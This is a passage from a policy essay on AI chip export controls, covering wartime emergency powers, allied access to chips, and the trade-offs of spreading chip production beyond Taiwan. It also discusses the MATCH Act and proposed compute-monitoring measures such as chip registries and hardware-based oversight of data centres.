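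An emergency order can therefore achieve its purpose before a court rules on it, but a longer-lasting order would be more likely to be struck down. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks.

Commerce chose the two models by name, with no compute threshold. Officials might prefer this approach in a war, because they could restrict a small but dangerous model as easily as a large one. But they can only name models they know about, and reports of large training runs would help them find unreleased ones.

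The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. After the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August the administration completed a "voluntary" framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that by October it was still unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Japan or Australia would need to know this before relying on an American model in a war.

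### Would the ban on China get stricter?

In earlier emergencies, the US government tightened its controls on rivals. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, it banned nearly all trade with China and kept the ban for over 20 years. In May 2020, early in the pandemic, BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In 2022, BIS announced broad controls on Russia the day it invaded Ukraine, and it introduced its AI chip controls on China that October, during the war.

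The United States traded little with China in 1950 or with Russia in 2022, so its trade bans then cost it less than a break with China would now. But a full war would stop most trade with China anyway. BIS could cancel unused licences and stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, but it could do nothing about the H200s already in Hong Kong.

The United States would be more likely to bargain away its chip export controls during a Chinese customs quarantine of Taiwan than after an attack. In a quarantine, China could offer to let TSMC's chips leave the island if the United States lifted the controls, and American companies losing billions of dollars would have good reason to support the deal. Washington has already suspended one export control during a dispute over rare earths. After an attack, any concession would help an army that was fighting Americans or their partners.

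### Would allies still get chips?

In April 2020 the Trump administration invoked the Defense Production Act to get masks from 3M, and asked the company to stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected, and within days the two sides agreed that the exports could continue. Germany had banned mask exports the month before, even to other EU countries. If governments treated close allies this way over masks, they could do the same with AI chips.

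A priority order can have a similar effect to an export ban. In 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on American raw materials. US officials said there was no embargo, but American vaccine makers had priority orders and their suppliers had to serve them first. A Japanese company could likewise hold a valid export licence for AI servers but receive none because suppliers had to fill priority orders first.

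The United States might instead give allies computing time in its own data centres. It could do this immediately, without putting more chips within range of missiles. But the allies would depend on undersea cables and on American decisions about whose work to run first. Japan would have a strong claim if it were hosting American forces and under attack, while a European company training a commercial model would probably have to wait.

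### Records and safety duties

A government at war would want to know more about where chips were, but a register of AI clusters that helps investigators find stolen chips could also help an enemy choose targets. Officials would probably keep tracking chips but classify the results, which would make it harder for allies and outside auditors to help.

The military would put pressure on safety duties. In February 2026, four days before the air war on Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). The company would not allow the Pentagon to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

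Rozenshtein argues that the government could have demanded Anthropic's existing model without the contract's restrictions, with some support from the DPA's broad wording on allocation. He sees a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because the law does not clearly let officials order a product that a company does not make. According to Lawfare, the administration dropped the DPA threat and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

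In February the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, and in June the Commerce Department wanted more limits on everyone else's. A war would strengthen both demands. The government could ask developers to give models to the military before they finish testing them, while delaying the public release of the same models.

State laws might not keep the controls in place during a war. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives companies some legal protection if following a DPA order makes them break another rule, and this protection does not expire with the rest of the Act. If a military order under the DPA forbade a developer to report a safety incident to California, the developer could use the order as a defence. The US president has no such power over the EU's AI Act, so European lawmakers would have to approve any waiver of its rules.

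Requirements to report to the government would be more likely to survive. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act's powers to gather information, and a wartime president could use the same powers to bring it back. Officials would want the figures because they would need to know which companies could build the strongest models. The government would probably drop requirements to publish information first.

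### Would other countries hold the line?

China's wartime chip production would depend less on American export bans than on whether other countries kept supplying its factories with machines, spare parts and chemicals.

The Dutch government has never let ASML send its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and since 2023 the Netherlands and Japan have restricted some older equipment too. China was still ASML's largest market in 2024, with over a third of sales. A stricter ban would hurt ASML less in a war, because chipmakers elsewhere would be competing for machines to replace Taiwan's factories. Stopping repairs could hurt China sooner than stopping sales, because its chipmakers already own many ASML machines and need parts and engineers to keep them running.

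Taiwan has its own export licensing rules, and in 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Officials in Taipei could enforce these rules only while they controlled the island's ports and factories. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

The Korean War suggests that allies might keep joint controls through a war over Taiwan, then relax them before the United States wanted to. In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods for China. The following year, the United States and its allies set up a committee that applied stricter export limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957, four years after the fighting ended, and other allies followed.

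Some countries never joined the Korean War embargo on China. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, agreed in 1952 to trade its rubber for Chinese rice, and the United States withheld aid in response. Malaysia and Thailand could make a similar choice today, since China is a major trading partner of both. The UN would be less help than in 1951, when the government in Taiwan held China's seat. Beijing holds it now and could veto any binding embargo in the Security Council.

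Neutral countries would not all behave alike. Singapore imposed its own export controls on Russia in 2022, while most of its neighbours did not. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but it might stop enforcing them against China during a war. American companies with data centres in Malaysia would still have to obey US law, so their chips would be less likely to be diverted to Chinese users than those belonging to local companies.

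### Would war end talks on verification?

Barnett considers a ban on large training runs that would rest on an agreement between the United States and China, in which each would bring in its allies and check the other's compliance. Barnett argues that a direct war would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and that rebuilding contact would be extremely hard even if both governments came to see AI as a threat to their survival. War would also push each side to build stronger AI if it thought this could give it a decisive military advantage.

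The pressure to build stronger AI is the more serious problem, because its results could outlast the war. Barnett rates geopolitical changes such as a war as difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible. Inspectors could start counting chips again after the fighting ended, but nobody could prove that every copy of a wartime model was gone, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

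Talks about AI between the two governments are also new. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the governments were expected to hold their first official dialogue on AI, after agreeing in May that safety measures were important. A war in the next year or two would cut off these talks before the countries had built anything like an inspection system.

History gives some reason to think that enemies can negotiate. Barnett acknowledges that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. The two countries also signed their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons in May 1972, less than three weeks after the United States mined the North Vietnamese harbour where Soviet ships delivered supplies. But they were not fighting each other directly.

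Russia and Ukraine agreed to joint inspections while they were at war with each other. In July 2022 they made separate agreements with Turkey and the UN to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Inspectors from both countries searched the ships near Istanbul together with Turkish and UN staff. The arrangement lasted a year, until Russia withdrew. Barnett therefore goes too far in saying that war makes basic diplomacy infeasible. Data centres would be much harder to inspect than grain ships, though, because a ship can stop in neutral waters, while an inspector at a data centre might learn how an enemy could disable it.

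Barnett recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, and they continued after their war in 1999. Each has promised not to attack the sites on the other's list. Without a similar promise, neither the United States nor China would want to give the other a list of targets.

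Scher and Thiergart describe a less revealing way to check data centres. Inspectors could limit how fast data moves in and out of small groups of chips, so that each group could still run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. The inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would still need to enter the building. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of development, so the two governments would have to prepare them before a war to use them soon after it.

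Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the United States might not need an agreement for a while if export controls and good security kept it far ahead of China. It could then limit its own developers without worrying that China would overtake them. This is plausible while American developers have several times as much computing power as Chinese developers, but it would be hard to persuade a president to use that lead for caution during a war.

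### Would scarce compute slow both sides?

If Taiwan's factories stopped, neither country could expand its computing power as quickly as before. But a government that wanted a stronger model could still move chips from other work to a single training project, so the slowdown would not necessarily weaken Barnett's argument.

Suppose the largest American project uses 5% of the country's AI computing power, and the total normally grows 2.5-fold a year. If growth stopped, the project would need 12.5% of the total after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three to be as large as it would have been. The government could make up for the lost growth for about three years by giving the project a larger share, although by the end ordinary users would have little left. Better algorithms would let the project do more with the same computing power.

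China could concentrate its chips in the same way. If both countries did so, a shortage might slow commercial AI while the most powerful models continued to improve.

The military would also need chips to run the models it already had, for example to analyse satellite images or find weaknesses in enemy computers. Each government would have to choose between using chips to run current models and using them to train better ones. In the Second World War, the United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, while Germany gave its programme a low priority from 1942, largely because officials doubted that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. War would add most to the pressure for stronger AI if leaders expected a long conflict or thought a new model would be ready within months.

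## Would spreading chip production make the controls sturdier or weaker?

Building more factories in allied countries would make the controls sturdier if the same few companies ran them. A blockade of Taiwan would do less damage, and BIS would still know whom to ask about new chips. New producers in countries that reject export controls would weaken the controls. Most current programmes add factories in allied countries, but progress is slow. A US bill to tighten limits on chipmaking machines has angered the Netherlands, and those limits depend on Dutch cooperation.

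### Why some researchers want production to stay concentrated

Barnett calls today's concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". If governments want to restrict the training of dangerous AI, they will need to know where almost all AI chips are. New chips are easiest to find because they come from so few factories. If governments recorded every chip as it left the factory, the number of unrecorded chips could only fall as old ones broke. A single large factory that didn't take part would make that number rise again.

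Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chip production than to find chips that companies have already sold. But if governments lost the ability to track production, he thinks they would find it difficult to regain. He therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking machines. At a minimum, he would allow exports only to countries likely to accept future inspections.

That minimum would allow TSMC to build in Arizona, Japan or Germany, so Barnett's advice conflicts less with spreading production than it first appears to. The advice depends more on which governments would admit inspectors than on how far apart the factories are.

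### Why others want to spread it out

The case for spreading chip production is that it works like insurance. In 2023 a Hoover Institution working group recommended that the United States subsidise a modest amount of new production and judge the subsidies mainly by how much they would reduce the short-term cost of a sudden disruption. The group did not think the country could or should become self-sufficient in chips.

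Spreading production would help even if it protected only part of the chip supply. If factories elsewhere kept supplying half of the pre-crisis flow, the world would have 58% of its expected computing power a year after Taiwan's production stopped, instead of 40%. Governments would also have some new chips to offer companies that followed the rules, and China would have less bargaining power in a customs quarantine.

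Spreading production is expensive, though. TSMC's managers estimated that running a leading factory in the United States costs about 50% more than in Taiwan. Perhaps half of the difference comes from having fewer suppliers, repair firms and skilled workers nearby, so the gap could shrink as the US industry grows.

AI companies can afford this premium more easily than carmakers can. Suppose an AI chip sells for $30,000 and costs $1,000 to fabricate. A 50% premium on fabrication adds $500, or less than 2% of the price. A company that makes car chips for a few dollars each would find the premium much harder to absorb. The Hoover group therefore wanted subsidies to cover older chips, memory and packaging as well as advanced processors.

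### What governments and companies are building

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing and a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. TSMC won a grant of up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories. The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026 it agreed to let Taiwanese companies building American chip factories import a limited number of chips without paying its chip tariffs.

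CNAS reported in May 2026 that TSMC planned five more factories in Arizona, for a total investment of $165 billion. Goldstein gives a higher figure of $250 billion for ten plants. The new factories will move some production out of China's reach. But customers have already booked all of the fourth factory's capacity, although construction has not begun, so the expansion won't leave much idle capacity for an emergency. TSMC's plan also includes two advanced packaging plants, which Arizona needs before it can supply finished AI chips without Taiwan.

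Japan has offered TSMC up to about ¥1.2 trillion for two plants in Kumamoto. The first opened in 2024 and makes older kinds of chips for products such as cars and cameras. Japan is also funding Rapidus, a new company that made its first 2-nanometre prototypes in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027.

The EU's 2023 Chips Act set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the EU was on course for only 11.7%. Intel cancelled a large German factory that year, and TSMC's plant in Dresden will make chips mainly for cars and industry. Smaller projects deal with raw materials. Semiconductor Today's *SEMI joins ReSiLient consortium* describes a €9.57 million effort to reduce Europe's dependence on imported silicon and silicon carbide. These efforts could help prevent another car chip shortage, but they would not replace Taiwan's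 AI chips.

Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries, coordinates policy on AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. By its June 2026 summit it had more than 20 supporters, and the United States had committed $50 million in foreign aid, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined that month, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Italy was due to sign a related agreement in July, according to Wang's *Italy, US to sign Pax Silica pact on AI, chip supply chains* (2026).

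CNAS thinks Pax Silica could help allies build a more resilient chip supply. Pax Silica's $50 million is only 0.03% of TSMC's $165 billion investment plan, so it will have to do this mainly by coordinating other people's investments. US officials have presented it as a way to promote growth and have put little emphasis on restrictions. One of its projects, Pax Pass, is a platform for moving valuable AI supply-chain goods between members. Pax Pass could also help track chips if members added serial numbers, but its announced purpose is to make trade easier.

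### Do more factories or more producers weaken monitoring?

When TSMC opens a factory in Arizona, BIS gains a site to visit, but the company to question is still TSMC, which knows who ordered each chip and how many it made. The factory is under American law, so officials have more power over it than over one in Taiwan.

A new producer in an allied country, such as Rapidus, makes monitoring somewhat harder. BIS has to rely on one more company to check its customers, and a newcomer with empty production lines has a strong reason to accept a doubtful order. Even TSMC has made mistakes. In 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's AI chips, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had reportedly made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company that denied doing business with Huawei. With several advanced chipmakers, a buyer rejected by one could try another,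 so the chipmakers would need to share warnings about suspicious customers.

Inspectors would also find it harder to tell whether a new producer was hiding chips. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large processors. It makes 420,000 usable ones if 70% work and 390,000 if 65% work. Inspectors who didn't know which percentage was right could overlook 30,000 processors. This uncertainty is greatest at a new factory, where the share that works can change quickly as engineers solve problems.

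Adding another processor factory would weaken monitoring less if memory production stayed concentrated, because regulators could use memory sales to detect hidden chips. If each AI chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 30,000 hidden chips would need 240,000 stacks. The three main memory makers' sales records could show that they had sold more stacks than the declared chips required.

None of these checks would work on a producer whose government refused to cooperate. China's SMIC already makes AI processors for Huawei, and CXMT is starting to make high-bandwidth memory. As they grow, American and allied records will cover a smaller share of the world's AI chips. The growth of a separate supply chain is therefore the main danger to monitoring. Several more TSMC factories in allied countries would do much less harm.

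### Could controls on chipmaking machines replace Taiwan as a chokepoint?

Dutch, Japanese and American companies make the machines that advanced chip factories need, so their governments could still restrict China's chip production if they lost access to Taiwan. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would tighten these restrictions. Members of Congress introduced it on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Its main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

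The original bill would have banned sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the older type that SMIC uses for its best chips. It also named five Chinese companies to restrict, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The committee's version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), instead required US agencies to list machines for which China and other "countries of concern" had no comparable product in high volume. If allies didn't adopt matching controls within 240 days, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to their exports. In November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) still gave this deadline as 150 days.

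The bill would also restrict repairs. American companies cannot service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop, because most repair engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to get, although Chinese and unauthorised suppliers could provide some.

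ASML objects that the bill would speed up China's own equipment industry, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a financial stake in the bill, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But the objection is still reasonable, because a Chinese factory that can't buy Dutch or Japanese machines will buy Chinese ones, and their makers will gain money and experience.

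The strength of the objection depends on the machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material, are already close to the standard that advanced chips require. Banning foreign versions could therefore help Chinese toolmakers more than it slows chip production. China is much further behind in lithography, where a ban might hold back its advanced chipmaking for years. This difference supports the committee's test of whether China has a comparable product, if officials apply it strictly and remove machines from the list when China catches up.

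Controls on machines would do little in the first months of a Taiwan crisis, because they would not affect China's existing chips or the machines its factories already owned. They would matter more in a long crisis, when Huawei tried to expand production. The committee's version could also give Chinese factories up to 300 days to stockpile machines and parts, because the Commerce Department could extend the 240-day deadline once by up to 60 days.

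The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to Xinhua. The Netherlands still joined Pax Silica in June despite the dispute (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). The United States has tried to force allies to follow its policies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months.

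ChinaTalk thinks the damage to alliances would be limited, since years of negotiation have not closed the gaps and allies have bigger disputes with Washington. It also sees an advantage in a law, which presidents could not bargain away in trade talks the way they could the affiliates rule. ChinaTalk describes the controls as almost permanent, but the committee's version would expire after five years.

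In early December it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the MATCH Act in 2026. In July lawmakers had moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, included new chip restrictions (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego had said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

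### What could governments prepare before a crisis?

New factories take years to build, but governments could prepare other measures sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure hardware that could check how data centres use their chips.

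| Measure | Where it helps most | Main cost | Supporters | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry that starts at the factory | A surge in smuggling | Every seller has to keep records | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not worldwide for AI chips, but governments trace medicines this way |
| Reserves of chips or materials | Shortages and short blockades | Billions of dollars for AI chips, less for materials | Hoover Institution, for selected chips | Yes, including for helium and memory |
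| Allocation rules among allies | Loss of Taiwan | Some buyers give up chips | CNAS wants allies to have priority, but does not set out a formula | Yes for oil, but countries have never used the rules |
| Expiry dates on emergency waivers | Pandemics and wars | A rule may return too soon | The House committee, for the MATCH Act | Yes, with mixed results |
| Oversight at data centres | Smuggling and loss of Taiwan | Inspectors or new hardware | Barnett, Petrie and colleagues | Not on the scale they propose |

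In a registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's identity, and every later seller would add the new owner and location. If each update cost $10 and a chip changed hands three times, the registry would add $30 to the cost of a chip worth about $30,000. The registry could not stop someone from lying about a sale, but investigators would know who last admitted to having the chip. Setting up the registry could take a long time. A 2013 US law to trace individual packages of prescription medicines gave companies ten years to comply, and regulators then had to give many of them longer.

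A reserve of AI chips would be a poor investment because the chips age quickly. A stockpile of 100,000 H100s would have cost $3.4 billion at their release price and held about 0.5% of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At recent growth rates, that share would fall to 0.08% in two years. The Hoover group also warned that industry uses too many kinds of chip for the government to stockpile them all. It suggested buying key military chips years in advance and giving a 25% tax credit to companies that hold more than 45 days of stock.

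Reserves of materials and parts make more sense, because a small amount can keep a factory running. Huawei, for example, has used China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory since the United States restricted sales. That stockpile also shows how reserves can undermine controls, and Barnett warns that governments might hoard AI chips before an international limit took effect. Allies should therefore include any reserve of AI chips in the registry, and build reserves when supply is plentiful, since buying during a shortage would make it worse.

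Allies could agree in advance on how to share chips if Taiwan's production stopped. Each country could receive the same percentage of its previous year's deliveries, with some chips set aside for defence and hospitals. The formula should use deliveries rather than orders, because buyers inflate their orders when they expect a shortage. The International Energy Agency has had a similar system for oil since the 1970s. Its members have released oil from their reserves together several times but have never used the rules for dividing supplies. Governments might be just as reluctant to share chips, but allies could at least cite the agreement if Washington put its own orders first.

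The pause in New START inspections became permanent. An expiry date could prevent that with an emergency waiver, but only if officials cannot keep renewing it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still extending it every year in 2025. The House committee's version of the MATCH Act allows only one 60-day extension, which four cabinet secretaries must approve. Waivers for chip inspections could have a similar limit, with longer extensions only if Congress approved them.

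Oversight at data centres would be especially useful if Taiwan's factories stopped, because it covers chips already in use. Inspectors and cameras could monitor existing machines, but Petrie and colleagues' design would need new ones, with each AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof case alongside a second processor that could check, for example, how much computation went into training a model. A group of governments could control the rules, so that none could change them alone. Nobody has built the full system, and if production stopped before it was ready, most of the world's chips would not have it.

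Barnett also wants AI companies to rent computing power from large, monitored data centres instead of buying chips for many small ones. This would make oversight cheaper, but the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show the danger of putting too many chips in one place. Governments could reduce the risk by having a few cloud companies spread their chips across more sites in different regions. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit but would still deal with the same few owners.
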